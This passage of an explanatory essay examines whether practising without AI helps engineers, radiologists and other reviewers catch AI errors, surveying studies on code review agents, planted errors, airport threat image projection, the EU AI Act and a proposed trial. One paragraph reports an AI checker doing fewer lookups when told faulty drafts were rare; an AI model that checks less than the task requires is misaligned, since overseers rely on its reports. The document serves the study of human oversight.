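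Engineers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to, and their reluctance may partly reflect METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50. But people who avoid unaided work get less practice at it. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner after losing AI help, which may be an early form of the same problem.

The longest record of programmers' skills comes from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for elite student contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of those contests, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to perform better without AI.

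Strong programmers may use AI to get more out of their practice, while weaker ones may use it to avoid practising. Or the contests may select people who use AI well. The study can't show which explanation is right because users chose how to practise. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so some of the measured improvement may be the AI's work.

### AI-free practice in software teams

Companies rarely seem to require engineers to practise without AI. The clearest example is No AI Fridays, a website that encourages software teams to switch off their AI assistants once a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. Teams may keep using AI tools that review code, because people can learn from the comments. The only participant listed is htmx, an open-source tool for building web pages. The site is written partly as a joke and reports no results.

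Its case for the policy is also weak. One study it cites, Shen and Tamkin's trial, didn't test whether a day without AI preserves anything. The more AI speeds up a team's work, the more output the team loses on a day without it, yet the site argues that large productivity gains make such a day easy to spare. METR's returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true effect could be zero. If AI did save 18% of the time, working one day in five without it would reduce a team's weekly output by about 4%. If AI multiplied output by 45, the loss would be almost 20%.

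Amazon has told its engineers that not every task needs AI, Kobie reported in *Our most prolific engineers* (2026). The engineers might do more work unaided as a result, but the reported reason is surging use of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for text, rather than a wish to protect skills.

Individual habits are easier to find than policies. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes employees who worry about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) reports that several of the company's engineers deliberately practise without Claude. One of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described a personal rule of never using a function without understanding the reason for it. That rule doesn't require any time without AI, and it resembles what the more successful AI users did in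 Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Advice in the press is similarly personal. Fortune's *AI is boosting productivity* (2026) suggests that workers might set aside some space for working without AI. TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away* quotes an Anthropic engineer's warning. None of these accounts measures whether regularly working without AI helps.

Teams could also practise in more specific ways, but public accounts of software teams doing so are hard to find:

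- **Unaided debugging drills.** A colleague restores an old bug in a copy of the program, and the engineer has to find the cause without AI. This practises the skill with the widest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and the team already knows the answer.
- **Writing a component by hand first.** The engineer writes a small part of the program, then compares it with the AI's version. As with unaided-first reading in medicine, the comparison gives immediate feedback.
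- **Outage exercises.** The team has to repair a simulated failure while its AI tools are unavailable. Ordinary programming can usually wait until the tools return, but a broken payment system can't.

Engineers may cheat in any of these exercises. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings, but employees might resent having their screens recorded. METR's experience suggests that on AI-free days, engineers may also put off hard tasks until they can use AI again.

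### Can automated checks replace human reading?

An engineering manager could object that people no longer need to read code closely, because tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers can check it. Many projects already work this way. The counts in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) imply that about 39% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in popular GitHub projects had any recorded review. A person helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests, although people may have read others without leaving a comment.

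The results so far don't look disastrous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written changes that projects had accepted. The agents' changes introduced bugs less often at all four stages of a project's life, though the difference was statistically significant only at the last stage. But agents may have been given easier tasks, and the study covers only changes that had passed whatever checks the projects used.

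AI reviewers have also improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, at about $3 per review. The best result from a model available five months earlier was 47.7%, and current models probably do better.

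Human reviewers had originally caught half of these bugs, but only because Yang and colleagues chose the bugs that way. The 50% therefore doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The benchmark can show how far people and the best agent caught different bugs:

| Who caught the bug at review | Share of bugs |
|---|---:|
| Both the human reviewers and the agent | 40% |
| Only the agent | 32% |
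| Only the human reviewers | 10% |
| Neither | 18% |

Removing the human reviewers would have let through another 10% of the bugs, far fewer than removing the agent would have. The set also excludes bugs that nobody has discovered.

Combining the two may not work as well as the table implies, because an AI's comments can change what people look for. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who were given AI-generated reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

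The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On code from two large private projects at one company, the detection rate fell by as much as 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those projects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Some agents also accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did. This weakness matters more when another AI has written the description.

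People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas human reviewers also shared knowledge and discussed testing. Projects adopted 56.5% of the changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The gap is so large that many of the AI suggestions were probably not worth adopting, though developers may also ignore some good ones.

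Tests have a different weakness. They check only the behaviour somebody thought to test. The bugs found after a change went live had presumably passed both the project's tests and its human review. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. This could happen even without AI. Planners at the Finnish accounting firm left a necessary function out of the new system, so tests based on their plan would all have passed.

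A formal proof is stronger, because it can show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. But the specification may be wrong. If it requires a shop to refund the full price of any returned item, a program that provably does so will give too much cash to a customer who paid half the price with a voucher. Someone has to catch that mistake by reading the specification, which may be much shorter than the program. Proofs could therefore save engineers from reading a lot of code, as long as the engineers still understand what the program is supposed to do.

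The manager's objection is therefore strongest for small, self-contained changes, where the best agents may already find bugs more reliably than most people. Practice at finding simple mistakes in a few lines of code may soon have little value. Engineers would do better to practise finding faults that depend on how distant parts of a program work together, or on what its users need.

A company could find suitable cases with the method Yang and colleagues used to test agents, which traces each known bug back to the change that introduced it. Of 40 bugs they checked by hand, 37 were valid. They recommend that companies build such collections from their own code. The company could have engineers review some of these changes without AI, choosing engineers who hadn't worked on them, and repeat the test with a second set months later. If engineers normally found half the bugs, detecting a fall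 to 40% would take at least 390 reviews in each round, by the same formula as for colonoscopy, or about 20 reviews from each of 20 engineers.

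## Reviewers of AI output: does unaided work help them catch errors?

Employers usually want engineers to catch more of the AI's mistakes while working with it, and hospitals want the same from radiologists who check AI-read scans. Practising without AI will probably make engineers better at finding bugs without AI, but the question here is whether it also helps people review AI output. A test would compare two groups of reviewers who do the same AI-assisted work, one of which also does the task alone at intervals. Unaided practice helps if that group later catches a larger share of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct output. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

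No trial seems to have tested whether unaided work helps reviewers catch modern AI's errors. The closest evidence is the flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring in that experiment, but a larger study failed to reproduce the effect. There is little research on human review in general. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators who work from public information, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports about cyber threats as often as authentic ones.

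### Two recent experiments that come close

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether withholding AI advice changes how readily people accept it later. The 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, answering each one before seeing the AI's advice. One group got no advice on two of the middle four decisions, but everyone got advice on the last two. On those last two, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted the advice 53% of the time if it had been withheld earlier, and 38% if they had received it throughout. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower when advice had been withheld (68% against 73%), but that difference could be due to chance.

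Time without AI therefore made the self-rated experts more willing to follow it, which counts against the hope that AI-off sessions will make people more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether they would also have followed bad advice, because the advice was always sound. The researchers had also told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, which gave them a good reason to follow it. A fixed schedule, such as switching off a hospital's AI every Thursday, wouldn't give doctors that reason.

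In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people caught errors. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

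Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and some defects were much harder to catch than others, though the difference remained after the team adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure as afterwards. A visible failure differs from a period of unaided work, but if the alertness it produces fades after one uneventful task, a monthly day without AI is unlikely to keep reviewers alert.

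### Why skill is only part of checking

A reviewer has to look at the faulty part of the output, recognise the fault, and then act on that judgement instead of giving way to the AI. As a rough formula:

share of AI errors caught = *l* × *r* × *h*

- *l* is the share of errors that the reviewer examines closely enough to have a chance of noticing.
- *r* is the chance of recognising an error after looking closely.
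- *h* is the chance that the reviewer holds to that judgement and rejects the output.

Unaided practice should mainly raise *r*, or stop it from falling. It can do little for reviewers who barely look at the output, or for those who abandon correct judgements, as many of the doctors and students classifying heart sounds did.

The first argument for unaided practice is that it maintains skill. Nobody has shown this for AI-off sessions, but research on airport security screeners offers some indirect support. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, in which those who did more computer-based training got better at detection. The gains were large up to about 50 hours and smaller after that. Screeners typically do this training without automated help, so it counts as unaided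 practice. But the study measured how well they found weapons, not how well they noticed a machine's mistakes.

### Do skilled people catch more of the AI's errors?

More experienced people seem better at resisting wrong AI output. The mammogram figures below come from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, as Sánchez reports it. The tutoring figures come from *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.

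| Task | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rating mammograms | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 46% |
| Checking an agent's code | Silent defects caught | 17% | 57% |
| Judging praise | Correct when the AI was wrong | 20% | 30% |

The coding result supports the argument best. Detection rose with self-rated Python skill, from beginners to intermediate programmers (39%) to advanced ones, but had no clear relation to how much people had used AI agents. Knowing how to do the work apparently helped people check it. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

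The tutoring result is less encouraging. Without AI, the tutors were no better than the others at judging praise (70% correct against 71%), so greater skill can't explain why they resisted the AI's mistakes. They were less inclined to follow its suggestions, and overrode correct ones too. Over the whole experiment, they scored 71% against the others' 75%. An employer who counted only the AI errors that people rejected would have mistaken this reluctance for good judgement.

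The mammogram experiment compared readers with different levels of experience and didn't test how well they read without AI. The groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital could not have told from ordinary results who would resist a wrong one. Experience also includes years of seeing cases turn out badly and having to answer for decisions, which an hour of unaided work each week can't reproduce.

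Chavaillaz and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern, but their result doesn't show that expertise makes people gullible. They had 30 certified screeners and 31 students search X-ray images for guns and knives, half of them with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The screeners detected more weapons and agreed with the aid more often than the students did. The aid never missed a weapon, and most of its alarms were for bags that contained one, so a better screener would agree with it more often just by being right more often.

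People may also fall back on doing the task themselves when they are supposed to be checking the AI's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests mostly started grading the tests themselves and comparing the marks. Skill at grading helps directly with this method, but regrading loses much of the time the AI was meant to save. Some participants later proposed concentrating on tests with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Choosing tests this way requires knowing the AI's weaknesses, which people can't learn while it is off.

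### Skilled reviewers who don't look

Sánchez describes an experiment that shows unusually well the difference between having a skill and using it. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% when reading alone and 39% when reading with the AI, so they had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed when using it.

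In the formula, *r* was at least 0.71, so *l* × *h* was at most 0.39/0.71, or 0.55. If practice raised the readers' unaided detection from 71% to 81% and changed nothing else, they would find about 45% of these cancers with the AI on. Getting them to read as carefully with the AI as without it would raise the figure to 71%. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the gap between detection with and without the AI may be narrower in a clinic. But unless it is much narrower, keeping readers' skills sharp would help less than getting them to read as carefully with the AI on.

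Reviewers can't easily tell when they have looked too little. In the coding experiment, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught one. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, though it is an imperfect sign of care because people who found a defect also spent time fixing it.

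### Planted errors and airport screening

Seeded errors address attention more directly than unaided work does, because the reviewer encounters them while using the AI. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three purposes for it: making threats less rare, since people miss more of them when they seldom appear; giving screeners feedback that real work almost never provides; and measuring their performance. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening.

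Screeners catch most of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners detected 88% at the airport they studied, and earlier studies reported between about 80% and 90%. These figures don't show that the projections improve detection, because they include no comparison with screeners who work without projections. They may also overstate how well people would detect a real bomb, because a screener could learn to spot bad editing instead of weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

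An employer could avoid much of this by planting mistakes that the AI has made before. A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a week, of which 1% are wrong, meets about two errors a week and may never hear about the ones they miss. Planting two more a week would double the number they meet and guarantee feedback on half of them. Measuring one person this way would still be slow, because estimating a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, or nearly a year at that pace. Software must also remove every planted error before the work reaches a customer.

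Feedback may be the most useful part. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that after a few rounds in which people learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to match its accuracy. The paper notes that people at work rarely get such clear feedback. In the coding experiment, participants caught 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. This suggests that feedback helped, but everyone saw those results, so familiarity with the tasks may explain the improvement instead.

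Planted errors and unaided practice could complement each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI-written software, suggests scheduling unaided practice to keep reviewers competent and planting errors to keep them vigilant. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the tool with how often the tool is wrong. If a tool gets 5% of cases wrong, a reviewer who has never rejected anything is not checking its output properly.

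### Shorter shifts, second reviewers and AI that finds flaws

Shorter shifts are the easiest alternative to try, but trials that compare them with unaided practice are hard to find. They should help if reviewers are tired, but would help less if reviewers have stopped checking because the AI is usually right, since a break doesn't change that.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because two people tend to miss the same hard errors. In the coding experiment, the share of participants who caught a silent defect ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest. Suppose reviewers had an 8% chance of catching half of all errors and a 75% chance of catching the other half. One reviewer would catch about 42% of the errors, and two working separately would catch 55%. If every error had the same 42% chance of being caught, two reviewers would catch 66%. The gain would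 be smaller still if each reviewer relied on the other to be careful.

In breast screening, AI support has done better than a routine second reader. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial tested a whole screening system, so it doesn't show how well radiologists caught the AI's errors, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra person is the safest addition.

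AI tools can also check finished work for flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, and too many of them could lead people to stop reading a tool's comments.

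An AI reviewer can also check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts based on company accounts, and some of the drafts contained one wrong figure. The model caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. But when the prompt gave the share of faulty drafts as 3% instead of the true 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Employers who use AI to check AI therefore also need to plant errors for the AI checker.

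Making the AI's work easier to inspect may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display people used to check an AI agent's work so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

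On the evidence so far, AI tools that look for flaws have the best detection figures, and planting errors is the best way to learn whether human reviewers are paying attention. No comparable figures exist for unaided practice.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Unaided practice may preserve a skill that is no longer good enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an invented language, each with two possible answers. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. They scored about 55% before consulting the model and 71% afterwards. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all of them.

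An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging result: people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably done well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Reviewers lose that advantage as models' knowledge grows.

People can catch some errors made by a system that knows more than they do. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, each person got one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer. Only one of them reported already knowing it. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The half of participants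 who had first read the model's arguments for both answers did better than the rest on the questions it had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

Whether a reviewer can still spot an error depends on what they need to spot it. The last column of the table below is a judgement, since nobody has tested it.

| Kind of error | What the reviewer needs | Would unaided practice help? |
|---|---|---|
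| The output contradicts itself | Close reading and good questions | A little |
| A figure doesn't match its source | The source and enough time | Hardly |
| The output ignores what the client wanted | Knowledge of the client | Yes, if practice includes defining the task |
| Something important is missing | An idea of what a full answer contains | Probably |
| The reasoning is wrong in a way beyond the reviewer's ability | A more capable person or tool, or a way to test the result | No |
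| The system is unreliable across many cases | Results from all of those cases | No |

The best remaining argument for unaided practice may be that it helps reviewers notice omissions. Someone who regularly writes whole answers from scratch knows what they should contain, and so has more reason to ask what is missing than someone who only reads finished answers. All of Litvak's AI systems missed the same seven omissions, so it would be useful to know whether practised psychologists catch them.

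The opposite extreme is unreliability that shows only across many cases. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial sepsis-warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. In an evaluation of more than 38,000 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Because they saw one alert at a time, even excellent clinicians could not have worked out those rates at the bedside.

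A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can also help by flagging possible errors instead of overruling it. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% right, and its reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to its own. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will disagree with the AI 230 times, and the AI will be wrong in 40 of those cases. If practice raises the reviewer's accuracy to 90%, they will disagree 140 times, and the AI will be wrong in 45. In both cases, overruling the AI at every disagreement would add more errors than it fixed. But if a test or a specialist can settle each disagreement, the practised reviewer finds more errors with far fewer investigations. Without such a check, the reviewer should usually defer to the AI, so the practice doesn't help.

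The value of practice on ordinary days also shrinks as automated checking improves. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model this with the sensitivity index from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of errors a reviewer catches, *F* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations. In the model, the squared *d*′ of a person and an automated checker together is the sum of their separate squared *d*′ values. With *F* fixed at 5%, the example implies that a well-practised reviewer raises detection from 47% to 87% when the checker is weak, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% when it is strong.

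An organisation with a strong checker therefore has little reason to keep up practice until the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice and catches only 21.5% of errors when it first loses the checker, compared with 75% for the organisation with the weakest checker, which keeps practising. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on people and software being partly interchangeable. The simulation does suggest that unaided practice for reviewers of a very good AI is more a safeguard against losing that AI than a way to catch more of its everyday errors.

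### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it does not require overseers to practise without AI. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

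These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. Ordinary coding assistants and bookkeeping programs probably aren't high-risk, so many reviewers of AI output will fall outside these rules.

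Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for practice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not eliminate the effect of the errors.

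An employer could reasonably choose to use unaided practice as evidence of competence under Article 26, since it is hard to call reviewers competent if they can no longer do the task. Van de Sande and colleagues mention the Act's duties when they call for training in AI literacy, but they propose AI-off practice separately.

Regulators set minimum amounts of practice in some other jobs. Chavaillaz and colleagues report that EU rules require airport X-ray screeners to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Gan and Gan note that licensed nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and all operators take an annual operating test. Regulators could easily write a similar rule for AI overseers, but they would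 have no trial results on which to base the number of hours.

### A trial that could settle it

A useful trial would recruit people who have reviewed the same AI's output for at least six months and randomly assign them to three groups. Everyone would spend one hour a week on the same set of archived cases and see the correct answers afterwards.

| Group | How they spend the weekly hour |
|---|---|
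| Unaided practice | They do the cases with the AI off |
| Error practice | They review the AI's output, with errors planted in one case in five |
| Comparison | They review the AI's output as it normally is |

All three groups would get the same time, cases and feedback, so any benefit of unaided practice could not be due to a break or extra attention. For the rest of the week, everyone would do their normal work with the AI on.

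The trial would run for six months. In the last ten weeks, researchers would hide 20 errors among the roughly 1,000 outputs that each person reviews. Most should be real AI mistakes, including omissions, because invented ones may look artificial. Participants would know that their work might contain planted errors but wouldn't learn which errors were planted until the end. In hospitals, researchers should add archived cases to the reading list instead of altering a real patient's result.

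The main outcome would be the share of hidden errors that people catch before approving the work. The researchers would also have to report how many correct outputs people reject, because the unaided group could catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. Everyone should take an unaided test at the start and the end to show whether the practice preserved any skill.

Suppose the comparison group catches 50% of the hidden errors. By the formula used for colonoscopy, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% takes about 387 hidden errors in each group. But one person's results tend to resemble each other, so the number has to be multiplied by

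1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* measures how strongly one person's results are correlated. With 20 errors each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9.

| Rise in the share of errors caught | Errors needed per group before the correction | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 points (50% to 55%) | 1,563 | 227 |
| 10 points (50% to 60%) | 387 | 57 |
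| 15 points (50% to 65%) | 170 | 25 |

A trial designed to detect a 10-point rise would need 171 people, or about 200 to allow for dropouts. That is large for one hospital but feasible for a software company or a group of screening centres. Ruling out a 5-point rise would take far more people, and a rise of that size might still be worth an hour a week if the errors are dangerous.

Gan and Gan propose a different study, in which teams would receive an automated checker in random order and take repeated tests without it. That would show whether the checker causes people's skills to decline. They would also randomise a training programme to see whether it prevents the decline, but their main outcome is how well people detect errors without the checker. A company that has not yet introduced its AI could combine the two designs.

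The researchers should also vary how soon the hidden errors appear after the weekly hour of unaided work. If the unaided group catches more errors only the next morning, the practice has restored attention temporarily, and short daily sessions would make more sense than weekly ones. If its advantage lasts all week and its unaided scores have also held up better, skill is the more likely reason. If its unaided scores improve but it catches no more of the AI's errors than the other group, employers should stop using AI-off sessions for this purpose and put the time into planted errors or better automated checks.
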